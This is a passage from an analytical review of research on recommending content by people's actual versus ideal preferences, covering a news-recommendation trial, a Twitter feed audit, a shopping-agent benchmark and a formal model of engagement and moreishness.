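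The researchers concluded that the models were targeting the two preferences effectively. The differences in ratings were in the right directions but unequal in size. A participant who switched from the actual-preference model's article to the ideal-preference model's article gained 14.8 points on the ideal scale and lost only 4.4 on the actual scale. With both ratings weighted equally, the average would still have risen by about 5 points. The trial therefore compared an article that people wanted a little more with one that they endorsed a lot more, which favoured the ideal-preference models from the start.

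### The trial

Khambatta and colleagues pre-registered the main study, recording their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. They based the predictions on a pilot with 958 people. The main study's final sample was 6,488 new participants, with an average age of 36.

Each participant gave "read now" and "save for later" scores for the 42 posts. The survey software sent the scores to the models, which returned predictions for the ten unseen articles while the participant was still taking the survey. The software assigned each person at random to one of three conditions. In the actual condition, the system recommended the article with the highest predicted actual rating, and in the ideal condition, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating. In the control condition, it recommended one of the ten at random.

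Participants first judged the recommendation and the company behind it, and said how much they would pay per month for the service. They then chose between reading the recommended article and one drawn at random from a set of ten. Whatever they chose, they all read the recommended article and then gave their reactions.

Both kinds of personal recommendation beat the random one on every measure, so the forests had learned something useful about the articles. But sending everybody the same popular article would probably have beaten a random choice too, and the trial didn't include that condition. It therefore can't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from personalisation. The training data suggest that for ideal preferences it may have been a small part.

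The main comparison, between the actual and ideal conditions, covered only the 2,504 participants for whom the two sets of models picked different articles. All answers below are on 7-point scales, except the choice and the payment.

| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
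| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

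The actual-preference articles scored higher on choice and enjoyment, while the ideal-preference articles scored higher on every measure of endorsement. All these differences were statistically significant, and they matched ten of the eleven pre-registered predictions.

The data did not support the eleventh prediction, that people in the actual condition would be more likely to want similar articles in the future. Among participants who had chosen to read the recommended article, the condition made no difference. Among those who had declined it and then had to read it anyway, the ideal-preference article raised their answer by 0.27 points. Khambatta and colleagues suggest that people who would normally skip such an article might look for more like it once they have read one. They had not predicted this pattern, and the test for a difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.050,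 at the conventional threshold, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, feeling better off after reading rose by about 0.37 standard deviations, and enjoyment fell by about 0.26. Willingness to pay and intention to return, the two results of most interest to a company, each rose by only about 0.1. The increase in willingness to pay was 35 cents a month, measured with a hypothetical question to which almost half of the people in the pilot had answered zero.

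In this trial, people got more enjoyment from the article they were more inclined to choose. This also rules out one simple argument for ideal preferences, that recommending by them would make reading more pleasant. That argument would hold if people clicked on gossip out of craving and got little pleasure from it, as in Berridge and Robinson's account of addiction. A designer who prefers the ideal-preference recommendation has to value what readers think of their reading and accept that they will enjoy it somewhat less. Khambatta and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and write that targeting ideals is not "a strictly dominant approach".

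### Ten articles chosen for conflict

The researchers picked the ten articles in the pool from the 52 partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal ratings. This was a sensible way to make the conditions differ, but it means that the results describe what happens when the two preferences conflict more than usual.

Even with this pool, the models often picked the same article. If the three conditions were about equal in size, roughly 4,300 people were in the actual and ideal conditions, and the models picked different articles for about 58% of them. If an app switched all its users from actual to ideal preferences, the other 42% would see no change, so the average gain in feeling better off would shrink from 0.71 points to about 0.4. With a larger pool, the models might pick different articles more often, but with more ordinary articles the differences might also matter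 less.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how sharp the conflict is in ordinary feeds. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds by whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like those. They rated the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement algorithm 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, but among political tweets, the algorithm's selections scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. The question asked what users wanted to see without mentioning an ideal, so it may have missed part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that the conflict in a real feed is concentrated in some subjects, and that elsewhere engagement can be a tolerable guide to what people say they want.

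News readers' own lists of interests point to a looser connection. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had stated with the topics they clicked on. A user's most-clicked topic was on her list 77% of the time. But on average, only about 23% of the topics that were either on her list or among her most clicked were in both groups. Some of this mismatch may reflect temptation, and some may only reflect short lists and varied curiosity.

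The small number of articles also causes a statistical problem. With 2,504 people, the researchers could measure average reactions to these ten articles precisely, but they had far less information about how another ten would do. The ideal-preference models favoured personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, so part of the result may be that people feel better off after reading financial advice than after reading gossip. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with many different pools of articles to tell whether targeting ideals has a general benefit or whether the benefit came from a few useful articles.

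### The choice and the compulsory reading

Khambatta and colleagues treat choosing to read the recommended article as a click, but this choice differed from a click in a feed. Participants had to read something, and the alternative was an unknown article. A person using a news app sees other headlines next to the recommended one and can also close the app. In the ideal condition, 60% of participants preferred an unknown article to the one the models had picked for them. They might have turned it down more often if a gossip headline had appeared beside it, or less often if the other headlines had been dull. The 12-percentage-point difference is good evidence that the ideal-preference articles were less tempting, but a platform could not use it to forecast how many clicks it would lose.

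If only the people who wanted to read the article had done so, the experiment would have compared the reactions of two different kinds of people. Having everyone read it avoided this problem, but it meant that 60% of participants in the ideal condition and 48% in the actual condition read an article they had just turned down. That rarely happens outside an experiment, where a platform can only benefit its users with articles they open.

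The researchers anticipated this objection and pre-registered an analysis comparing people who had chosen to read with those who had not. They looked at the two groups separately and tested whether the effect of the condition differed between them. It did not differ for any outcome that had shown a significant effect. Adding age, income, politics and news habits to the analysis did not change the pattern of results.

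This partly answers the objection, because it suggests that people who would have opened the ideal-preference article anyway also felt better off for reading it. But the comparison is less reliable than the main one. The condition affected who chose to read, so the readers in the two conditions were no longer equivalent. An article that only 40% of people accept may attract a more serious-minded group than one that 52% accept. The analysis also doesn't account for the fact that fewer people would open the ideal-preference article.

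A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The assumptions are that 1, the lowest point on the scale, means no benefit, that only people who choose an article benefit from it, and that their answers match the averages in the table. Out of 100 people in the actual condition, 52 would read and gain 2.20 points each in feeling better off, for a total of 114. In the ideal condition, 40 would read and gain 2.91 points each, for a total of 116, so the advantage of the ideal-preference articles almost disappears. For time well spent, the actual-preference articles have the higher total, 149 compared with 130. These figures depend on an arbitrary zero point and ignore whatever people would do instead of reading, which might be better or worse for them. But the trial measured the value of an ideal-preference article once someone reads it, and a platform would have to multiply that by the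 chance that she reads it to estimate the value of recommending it.

Khambatta and colleagues also argue that the trial probably understates the possible effects, since a technology company with more data could predict preferences more accurately. Better predictions would probably widen the gap in endorsement, but they would also let the actual-preference models find more tempting articles, so the gap in choice could grow too. And most of companies' extra data is clicks and viewing times, whereas the forests used 84 considered answers about each person.

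### Returning to the service

After a single article, participants in a paid survey said how likely they were to use the service again. Nobody observed whether they would have done so. Their stated intentions are weak evidence of what they would do, because the experiment is based on the idea that people often fail to do what they would ideally like. For example, someone may sincerely intend to return to an app that recommends articles on pensions, but then open one that recommends gossip.

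The evidence from platforms is mixed. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. This supports the direction of the result, although those platforms used survey answers alongside engagement predictions rather than in place of them. Moving further from ranking by engagement can greatly reduce how much people use a platform. According to *Bonsai* (2025), Meta's experiments with partly chronological feeds in 2020 reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Chronological feeds aren't designed to serve users' ideal preferences, so these losses indicate how much use a platform may have at stake, but not how much it would lose with an ideal-preference feed.

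No replication of the trial appears to have been published as of October 2026, but later researchers have tested parts of the idea with other designs. Milli and colleagues used participants' ratings to assemble a timeline of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement timeline, but also fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The tweets came from people's real feeds, so the material was more realistic than a fixed pool of ten articles. But this was an exploratory simulation that re-sorted tweets people had already rated, so it needed no model to predict the ratings, and nobody used the resulting feed.

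Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants assembled an ideal feed for an imaginary person and judged it more satisfying and higher in quality than a feed built to maximise engagement. However, they were comparing their own work with an algorithm's, and the researchers had excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted. The study is therefore better evidence of what such people think a good feed should contain than of how many people would be happier with one.

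*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes field experiments with a news app that gave stronger evidence about what people actually read. Users could change how complex or opinionated an article was while the event it covered stayed the same. Customisation brought what people read closer to their stated preferences and made them more satisfied with their news. Most users showed a high and lasting demand for less opinionated, more factual articles. Holding the event constant also avoids comparing articles on different topics, such as finance tips and a paternity scandal. But the users set the controls themselves, so no model had to work out what they would ideally want.

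Other work uses targets that do not require a rating of every item. *Bonsai* lets people describe in their own words what they want from a feed and builds one to match. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests scoring posts against values. In the test, 141 people saw posts from their own Twitter feeds ranked by a specified value and by Twitter's engagement algorithm, and tried to identify which ranking was which. Both approaches can handle newly published articles, which the twenty forests could not. But they have to infer from a general goal or value whether a person would ideally want to read a particular article, whereas the forests learned this directly from people's ratings.

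Researchers can now also run trials long enough to observe whether people keep using a changed feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months. They found that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. They designed their ranking methods mainly to reduce political hostility, so we can't infer from these figures how targeting ideal preferences would affect use. But researchers could use the same kind of extension to assign people to an actual-preference or an ideal-preference feed and count how often each group came back.

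## Whether a reported ideal is a sound training label

Khambatta and colleagues trained their ideal-preference models on people's answers to one question, so the case for the models depends on whether those answers are worth predicting. A sound label would meet three conditions. It would reflect the person's own standard, not somebody else's. It would stay about the same if she answered again in slightly different circumstances, unless she had changed her mind. And it would predict something besides her answers to other survey questions, such as which accounts she follows or what she does in the evenings.

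As with the bias in clicks, more data would not help. If everyone overstates their interest in pensions, the forests will learn to predict the overstated interest.

### Approval, duty and wording

People may report whatever ideal sounds respectable. Milli and colleagues note that economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, partly because of demand characteristics, the cues in a study that suggest which answer the researchers want. A survey gives a fairly strong cue when it asks how much someone "actually" and "ideally" wants to read about a paternity scandal.

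One result of the news experiment fits this suspicion. A single article recommended to everyone received nearly as high an average ideal rating as the forests' personalized recommendations. This would happen if people were reporting a shared notion of respectable reading, but also if most people sincerely wished they knew more about money.

Data that combine self-reports with behaviour provide better evidence. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, achievement and care for others, and used a language model to score the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The average rank correlation between a person's stated values and those in the posts was 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. People's stated values also correlated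 with the values in posts they reposted, at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. People who had invented flattering answers would be unlikely to follow accounts whose posts matched those answers.

This evidence is limited because other users can see whom a person follows and what she reposts, so she may be keeping up the same appearance there as in the survey. The records also covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. And a broad value such as security is less specific than an ideal about one article. Still, the correlations show that self-reports of this general kind can predict what people do.

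The worry about duty is easier to address. If our reader thinks citizens should follow politics and accepts that standard, her high ideal rating for political news is a correct label, even though she gave it out of duty. The rating misleads only if she resents the duty, like the student whose parents want her to study medicine. Separate "ideal" and "ought" ratings would reveal such cases.

Wording is a harder problem, because it can change people's answers. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when they see its survival rate than when they see its death rate, although the two figures imply the same chances. The order of survey questions also changes answers. Some of these effects would not harm a recommender. For example, a phrase that raised every ideal rating by ten points would leave the ranking unchanged. But suppose our reader's ideal ratings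 are 70 for an article on pensions and 65 for an essay on loneliness, and she rates them 72 and 80 when asked how glad she would be to have read them. The recommender would then give her the pensions article under the first wording and the essay under the second.

An engineer could check for this by wording the question differently for different groups of people, training a model on each group's answers and comparing the articles the models pick. Khambatta and colleagues used one wording and asked for each rating once, so their data can't show how stable the ratings are.

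### A benefit measured in the same way as the label

In the news trial, every result that favoured the ideal-preference articles was also a self-report. If our reader believes that sensible adults read about pensions, that belief raises both her ideal rating for a pensions article and her answer when a survey asks whether the article left her better off. The two answers would then agree even if the article did nothing for her.

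The trial's design removes part of this problem. One group gave the ideal ratings that trained the forests and a different group reported the benefits, so nobody could have been trying to stay consistent with her own rating. Random assignment also spread habitual high raters evenly across the conditions. But a belief shared by both groups could still have produced the result by influencing the first group's ratings and the second group's reported benefits.

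To rule that out, researchers need an outcome that isn't measured by a questionnaire. They could check whether people who read the pensions article had changed their contributions three months later, or had returned to the site without a reminder. The correlations in Epstein and colleagues are more useful than the trial on this point, because the questionnaire and the list of followed accounts are separate kinds of evidence.

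### Preferences that people make up when asked

These objections all depend on the reader already having an ideal, which she reports well or badly. Psychologists who study constructed preferences question that assumption. They argue that people often form a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind. Kanwal and Tran trace this account to Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others.

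Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence comes from experiments, begun in the early 1970s, in which people considered two gambles of similar average value. One offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first gamble but named a higher selling price for the second. If they had been consulting a ranking in their heads, the choice and the prices should have agreed. Choosing seems to have drawn their attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize. On the strongest reading, there was no fact about which gamble they preferred until someone asked in a particular way.

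Our reader may never have considered how much she would like to want to read about pensions. If a survey has a slider from 0 to 100 for this, she will still pick a number, and it will look the same as one based on years of thought. But someone who has spent months trying to give up gossip sites already had an ideal before the survey. The objection therefore undermines some labels much more than others, and researchers need a way to tell which ones.

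### CoPref and CoShop

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, offer a model of people whose preferences are only partly formed. Their model, CoPref, describes a shopper by the set of product features about which she has an opinion so far. The set starts small and grows during a conversation with an AI agent, in a way that depends on the type of feature:

- A shopper already knows what she wants from a *search* feature, such as price, and only needs a question.
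- She has to see examples before she knows what she wants from an *experience* feature.
- She needs an explanation before she can have a view on a *credence* feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell.

The researchers tested this on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference straight away or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They went on to state a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of cases where they had asked for an explanation. A feature's type could also differ from person to person, depending on what they knew.

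Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference. Someone who has just seen three necklines may name one just to fill in the form, as the theory of constructed preferences would predict. The researchers would have had to ask again a week later to show that the help had produced a lasting preference.

They then built CoShop, a benchmark in which AI agents advise simulated shoppers on clothes, films and books. Each of the 100 shoppers in a domain stands for a real customer, and her target is the last item the customer bought or rated highly. A clothes shopper starts with opinions on about 4 of the roughly 37 features that matter for her target. The agent has up to five exchanges with her, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model that knows only the shopper's current opinions then picks one, and the agent succeeds if the pick is the target.

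Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help her form them. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% with CoPref shoppers. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% with CoPref shoppers in any domain. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they did not explain technical features without being asked. Replacing the descriptions in GPT-4.1 mini's messages with complete lists of features raised its success rate from 36% to 46%.

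These scores depend heavily on how the benchmark sorts features into types. Saracay and colleagues inferred the types from purchase records, and some of the results are odd. Every book shopper, for example, needs an explanation before she can have a preference about the author. Real customers would probably be easier to help in such cases. They would be harder to help in other ways, because CoPref assumes that one suitable example or explanation is enough to form a preference and that the shopper never forgets or revises it. The researchers acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications.

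The model's third feature, which matters more for ideal preferences, is that each shopper has a fixed target from the start. "Constructing" a preference means becoming aware of what that target is like. This suits someone who doesn't yet know that walking boots come in different widths but will notice if hers pinch. It doesn't address the stronger claim that there is no target. The target is also something a customer bought or liked, so it may reflect her actual preference rather than her ideal one.

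CoPref still suggests a better way to collect ideal ratings. A survey could let our reader answer "I don't know yet", then show her part of the article or explain why pension fees matter, and ask again. Engineers could give more weight to ideals that she could state without help, or that stayed the same when she was asked again. But the explanation may also persuade her that she ought to care about pension fees.

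### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured how far even a neutral conversation can move people's answers. In their preregistered experiment, 200 American adults each read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they wrote advice and filled in a short questionnaire about their own values.

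No one used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations but could not reply to it.

The main outcome was how much priority people gave to personal interests, such as achievement and independence, over tradition, security and the welfare of others. After the conversations, priorities moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), relative to the group that only read. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

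The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time for thought may explain some of the shift. Either way, people's answers about their values depended on what they had just been doing. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile of someone's values collected straight after a chat may partly reflect the chat, and they suggest measuring values beforehand, or again after a delay. The end of a long conversation about her career would therefore be a poor time for an assistant to ask our reader for her ideals.

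The quick return is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people's priorities are fairly steady. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores from different short versions of the questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.79, although participants completed all the versions in one session. But Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. A second rating after a week would filter out the effect of one passing conversation, but not the effect of a month of similar conversations.

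### Ratings of tweets from people's own feeds

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, collected stated preferences about posts that people would really have seen in their feeds, rather than about sweaters or other people's dilemmas. The 806 participants could each take the survey up to four times, and together they completed it 1,730 times. Each time, they rated the engagement algorithm's first ten tweets and the ten latest from accounts they followed, in random order and without knowing which list each tweet came from.

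The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
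| Reader's feelings about her own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that stated preferences contain information that engagement does not. Twitter's own experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but participants wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological list.

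Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by scoring each answer as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then keeping the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about the same share of its political tweets attacked the reader's opponents. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how their tweets made readers feel about either side.

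This side effect is a problem for anyone hoping that stated preferences will make feeds more civil, but it counts against the idea that people only say what sounds good. Participants who wanted to appear tolerant would presumably have said they didn't want to see attacks on their opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast the result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference rather than an automatic bias.

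The effect might be smaller on a real platform. The algorithm had chosen about half of the tweets for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers broke the ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, so the averages may not hold for the whole platform.

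### Wanting to see a post and ideally wanting to see it

The audit asked, "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like [this one]?" Platforms ask similar questions in their own surveys, such as how interested a user is in a post. Our reader could answer yes for a gossip story because it tempts her, which would be an actual preference. She could also think she is being asked to set a rule for her future feed, and answer no because she knows how she tends to spend her evenings. The researchers can't tell from her answer which way she understood the question.

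To answer "Would you ideally want to?", a user has to judge the desire itself. The two questions may well give different results for tweets from political opponents. Someone who finds the other side's tweets tiresome can honestly say she doesn't want to see them and still wish she were more willing to listen. In DeMarree and colleagues' research, many students wished they felt more warmly towards a racial group, so people sometimes disapprove of their own aversions. The audit therefore shows that people don't want tweets from the other side, but not whether they endorse that reluctance.

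Asking people about their values can give a different result from asking which posts they want. Epstein and colleagues compared each person's stated values with those in the posts that X's "For You" feed promoted from accounts they followed. The average correlation was −0.15, more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. In Milli and colleagues' audit, people had wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the alternative. The algorithm, year and participants also differed, so the change of question may not explain the different results. But people can want to see posts that conflict with their values, for example to argue with them.

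A researcher could measure the gap between actual and ideal preferences by asking people how much they want to see a tweet and how much they would ideally want to see it. For example, a reader might rate a thoughtful thread by a political opponent 30 out of 100 on the first question and 75 on the second. The thread would probably stay in a feed trained on the second answer but not in one trained on the first.

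## What engagement data alone cannot show

Platforms collect far more clicks and viewing times than survey answers, so it would be convenient if engineers could use this engagement data to infer what people ideally want. Kleinberg and colleagues, who came up with the example of the party guest and the bowl of chips, built a mathematical model to find out when this would work. They presented it at a conference in 2022 and published the full version in *Management Science* in 2024.

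The platform in the model cares only about its users' welfare, but it can observe only how long they stay. An altruistic outsider who wrote a browser extension to re-rank the feed would have the same problem if she had only the same records.

### One session, two decision-makers

The model splits each user into two parts. System 2 is forward-looking and decides whether to open the app at all. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's gains and losses as the user's utility, so utility in this model is closer to an ideal preference than to an actual one. (Not everyone agrees that system 2 is a person's true self.)

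Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value to system 2 of an item that the user still wants.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. They call this the content's moreishness.

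A session starts with the items that system 2 wants. Its interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Each of these items is worth v to the user but takes time worth W, for a net gain of v − W. System 1's interest makes no difference during these items, because the user would continue anyway.

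She may not be able to leave once system 2 has had enough. If the last item appealed to system 1, she goes on to another, and she continues until an item fails to appeal. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and each one costs her W. The two parts of the session together give

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so her utility and session length are both zero.

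Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and our reader can choose between two apps. On the gossip app, q and p are both 0.8. On average, she reads 5 items that she wants and 4 that she doesn't, so a session lasts 9 items and is worth 5 − 4 = 1. On the finance app, q is 8/9 and p is 0. She reads 9 items on average, all of which she wants, and gains 9. The average session is equally long on both apps, but the finance app is worth nine times as much to her.

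The next table shows what happens if the gossip app keeps q at 0.8 and makes its content more and more moreish.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | She stays away | She stays away | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who tried these versions in order would see sessions double in length and could reasonably think that users were happier, but then the users would leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gains nothing from them. This could explain why some people announce that they are deleting an account they had been using heavily.

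### Content manifolds

A platform controls p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features of its content such as topic, length or headline style. Each choice leads to some combination of the three numbers, which the platform does not see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach its content manifold. When engineers adjust a feed, they move along this manifold without knowing in which direction.

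Platforms usually judge such changes with an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Suppose the current feed has v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0, so sessions last 5 items and are worth 5. Better journalism might raise v to 2.05 and q to 0.85, and sessions would then last about 6.7 items and be worth 7. More teasing headlines might instead raise p to 0.625, and sessions would again last about 6.7 items but be worth only 3.3. Both changes would look equally good in an A/B test that measured average session length.

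Moreishness can benefit the user when the content that hooks system 1 is also more enjoyable to system 2. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. Under the formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user does best when p is about 0.55, where her session is worth about 6.5, compared with 5 when p is zero. Engagement and utility rise together up to that point. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer while their value falls, until they reach 14.5 items and are worth nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility on only part of this manifold, and session lengths do not show where that part ends.

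Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the feed with the longest sessions can be worse than the best available feed only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span but a lower value per item. The second case can happen to someone with perfect self-control. Suppose someone wants to learn how to fix a tap. With W = 1 and p = 0, a concise pair of videos (v = 4, q = 0.5) is worth 6 to her, while a rambling series of ten (v = 1.5, q = 0.9) is worth 5. She watches the whole series because each video is slightly better than her alternatives, and the platform records five times as much engagement. So correcting for temptation would not be enough to make engagement a reliable measure.

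Maximising engagement also works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, because the feed with the longest sessions is then nearly the best one for the user. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.1, v always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed would give sessions of 5 items worth about 5. The theorem then implies that the feed that maximises engagement is worth at most 0.73 less to the user than the best feed. In their conference poster, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most viewed one may be the best. But a platform with only engagement data can't check whether these conditions hold.

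### Data that would separate the gossip app from the finance app

An engineer could tell these two apps apart by looking at individual sessions rather than the average, since about 11% of sessions on the finance app would end after one item, compared with 4% on the gossip app. But this does not work in general, because the total number of items depends on p and q in the same way, so swapping them leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. If v were 4, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 would be worth 14 to the user, and a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 would be worth 2, but no number of recorded sessions could distinguish them. This is a special case of a broader result, that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how they go wrong.

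Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest adding small amounts of other data. A platform could ask some users how satisfied they were with a session and compare their answers with how long it lasted. On the finance app, every item adds 1 to utility, so longer sessions have higher utility. On the gossip app, sessions of every length contain on average one more wanted item than unwanted items, so their average utility is always 1. In other feeds, satisfaction might rise with session length at first and then fall, which would suggest content that is valuable but very moreish. The platform would need far fewer answers than it would to train a recommender, because it would only be checking how far to trust its engagement data. The answers would still have the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

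The platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with how much they do spend. In the model, the difference is the number of unwanted items, p/(1 − p), so the platform can calculate p from it. Our reader wants 5 items from the gossip app but reads 9, so the difference is 4 and p is 4/5. On the finance app, the difference is zero.

There is some recent evidence that this question measures something that session length does not. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in the same analysis, the coefficient for length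 fell to 0.18. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app, when W was probably high because they could have been sleeping or working.

These results fit the model but do not test it. Participants reported both the gap and the regret themselves, and someone who is annoyed with herself may exaggerate both. The sample was also small, and the participants were young. However, Ahmed and colleagues cite a much larger study by Lukoff and colleagues, which covered 86,402 sessions of app use. In that study, a session's length did not predict how meaningful or problematic it felt.

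A platform that learned p in this way should not simply try to reduce unwanted use to zero. A user who never opens the app has no unwanted use, and in the example where v = 2 + p, the best feed still involves about 1.2 unwanted items per session. The estimate of p is more useful for identifying which content makes engagement misleading.

The number of people who visit is another useful signal, and most platforms already record it. People differ in what else they could be doing, so suppose that W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across the population, with v = 2 and q = 0.8. When p is 0, everyone visits and reads 5 items. When p rises to 0.8, visitors read 9 items each, but only 61% of people still visit. At 0.9, visitors read 14 items each, but only 21% of people visit. The average session gets longer throughout because it leaves out everyone the feed has driven away. Total reading is also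 unreliable, since it rises from 5 to 5.5 items per person before falling to 3, and only the number of visitors falls from the start.

Changes to an app's design can also serve as experiments. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, because it gives system 2 a chance to decide but doesn't satisfy its interest. They show that a feed mixing kinds of content has the weighted average of their p, q and v. Suppose every tenth item on the gossip app becomes a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1. The average session then shrinks from 9 items to about 8, and its value rises from 1 to about 1.9. In a feed with a p of only 0.1, the same breaks would lower a session's value from about 4.9 to 4.3, because they would mostly interrupt people who were still enjoying themselves. If many users leave straight after a break, that is evidence that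 the content was moreish.

Autoplay has the opposite effect, making system 2 less likely to regain control. If a platform introduces it and people watch much more celebrity gossip but hardly any more science, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. The platform could then give engagement less weight when it ranks gossip. This inference depends on a belief about what autoplay does to people, which the engineer cannot get from the data.

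Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to the many apps that show a menu of previews rather than one item at a time. A longer menu gives system 2 better options but also makes it more likely that some preview catches system 1 first. If each preview has a 20% chance of doing so, a menu of five has a 67% chance. Choosing the menu that produces the longest sessions therefore tends to give users more options than is good for them. It can also give them too few, because users who fear getting drawn in may become choosier and leave sooner when the menu is long.

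### Steering the algorithm

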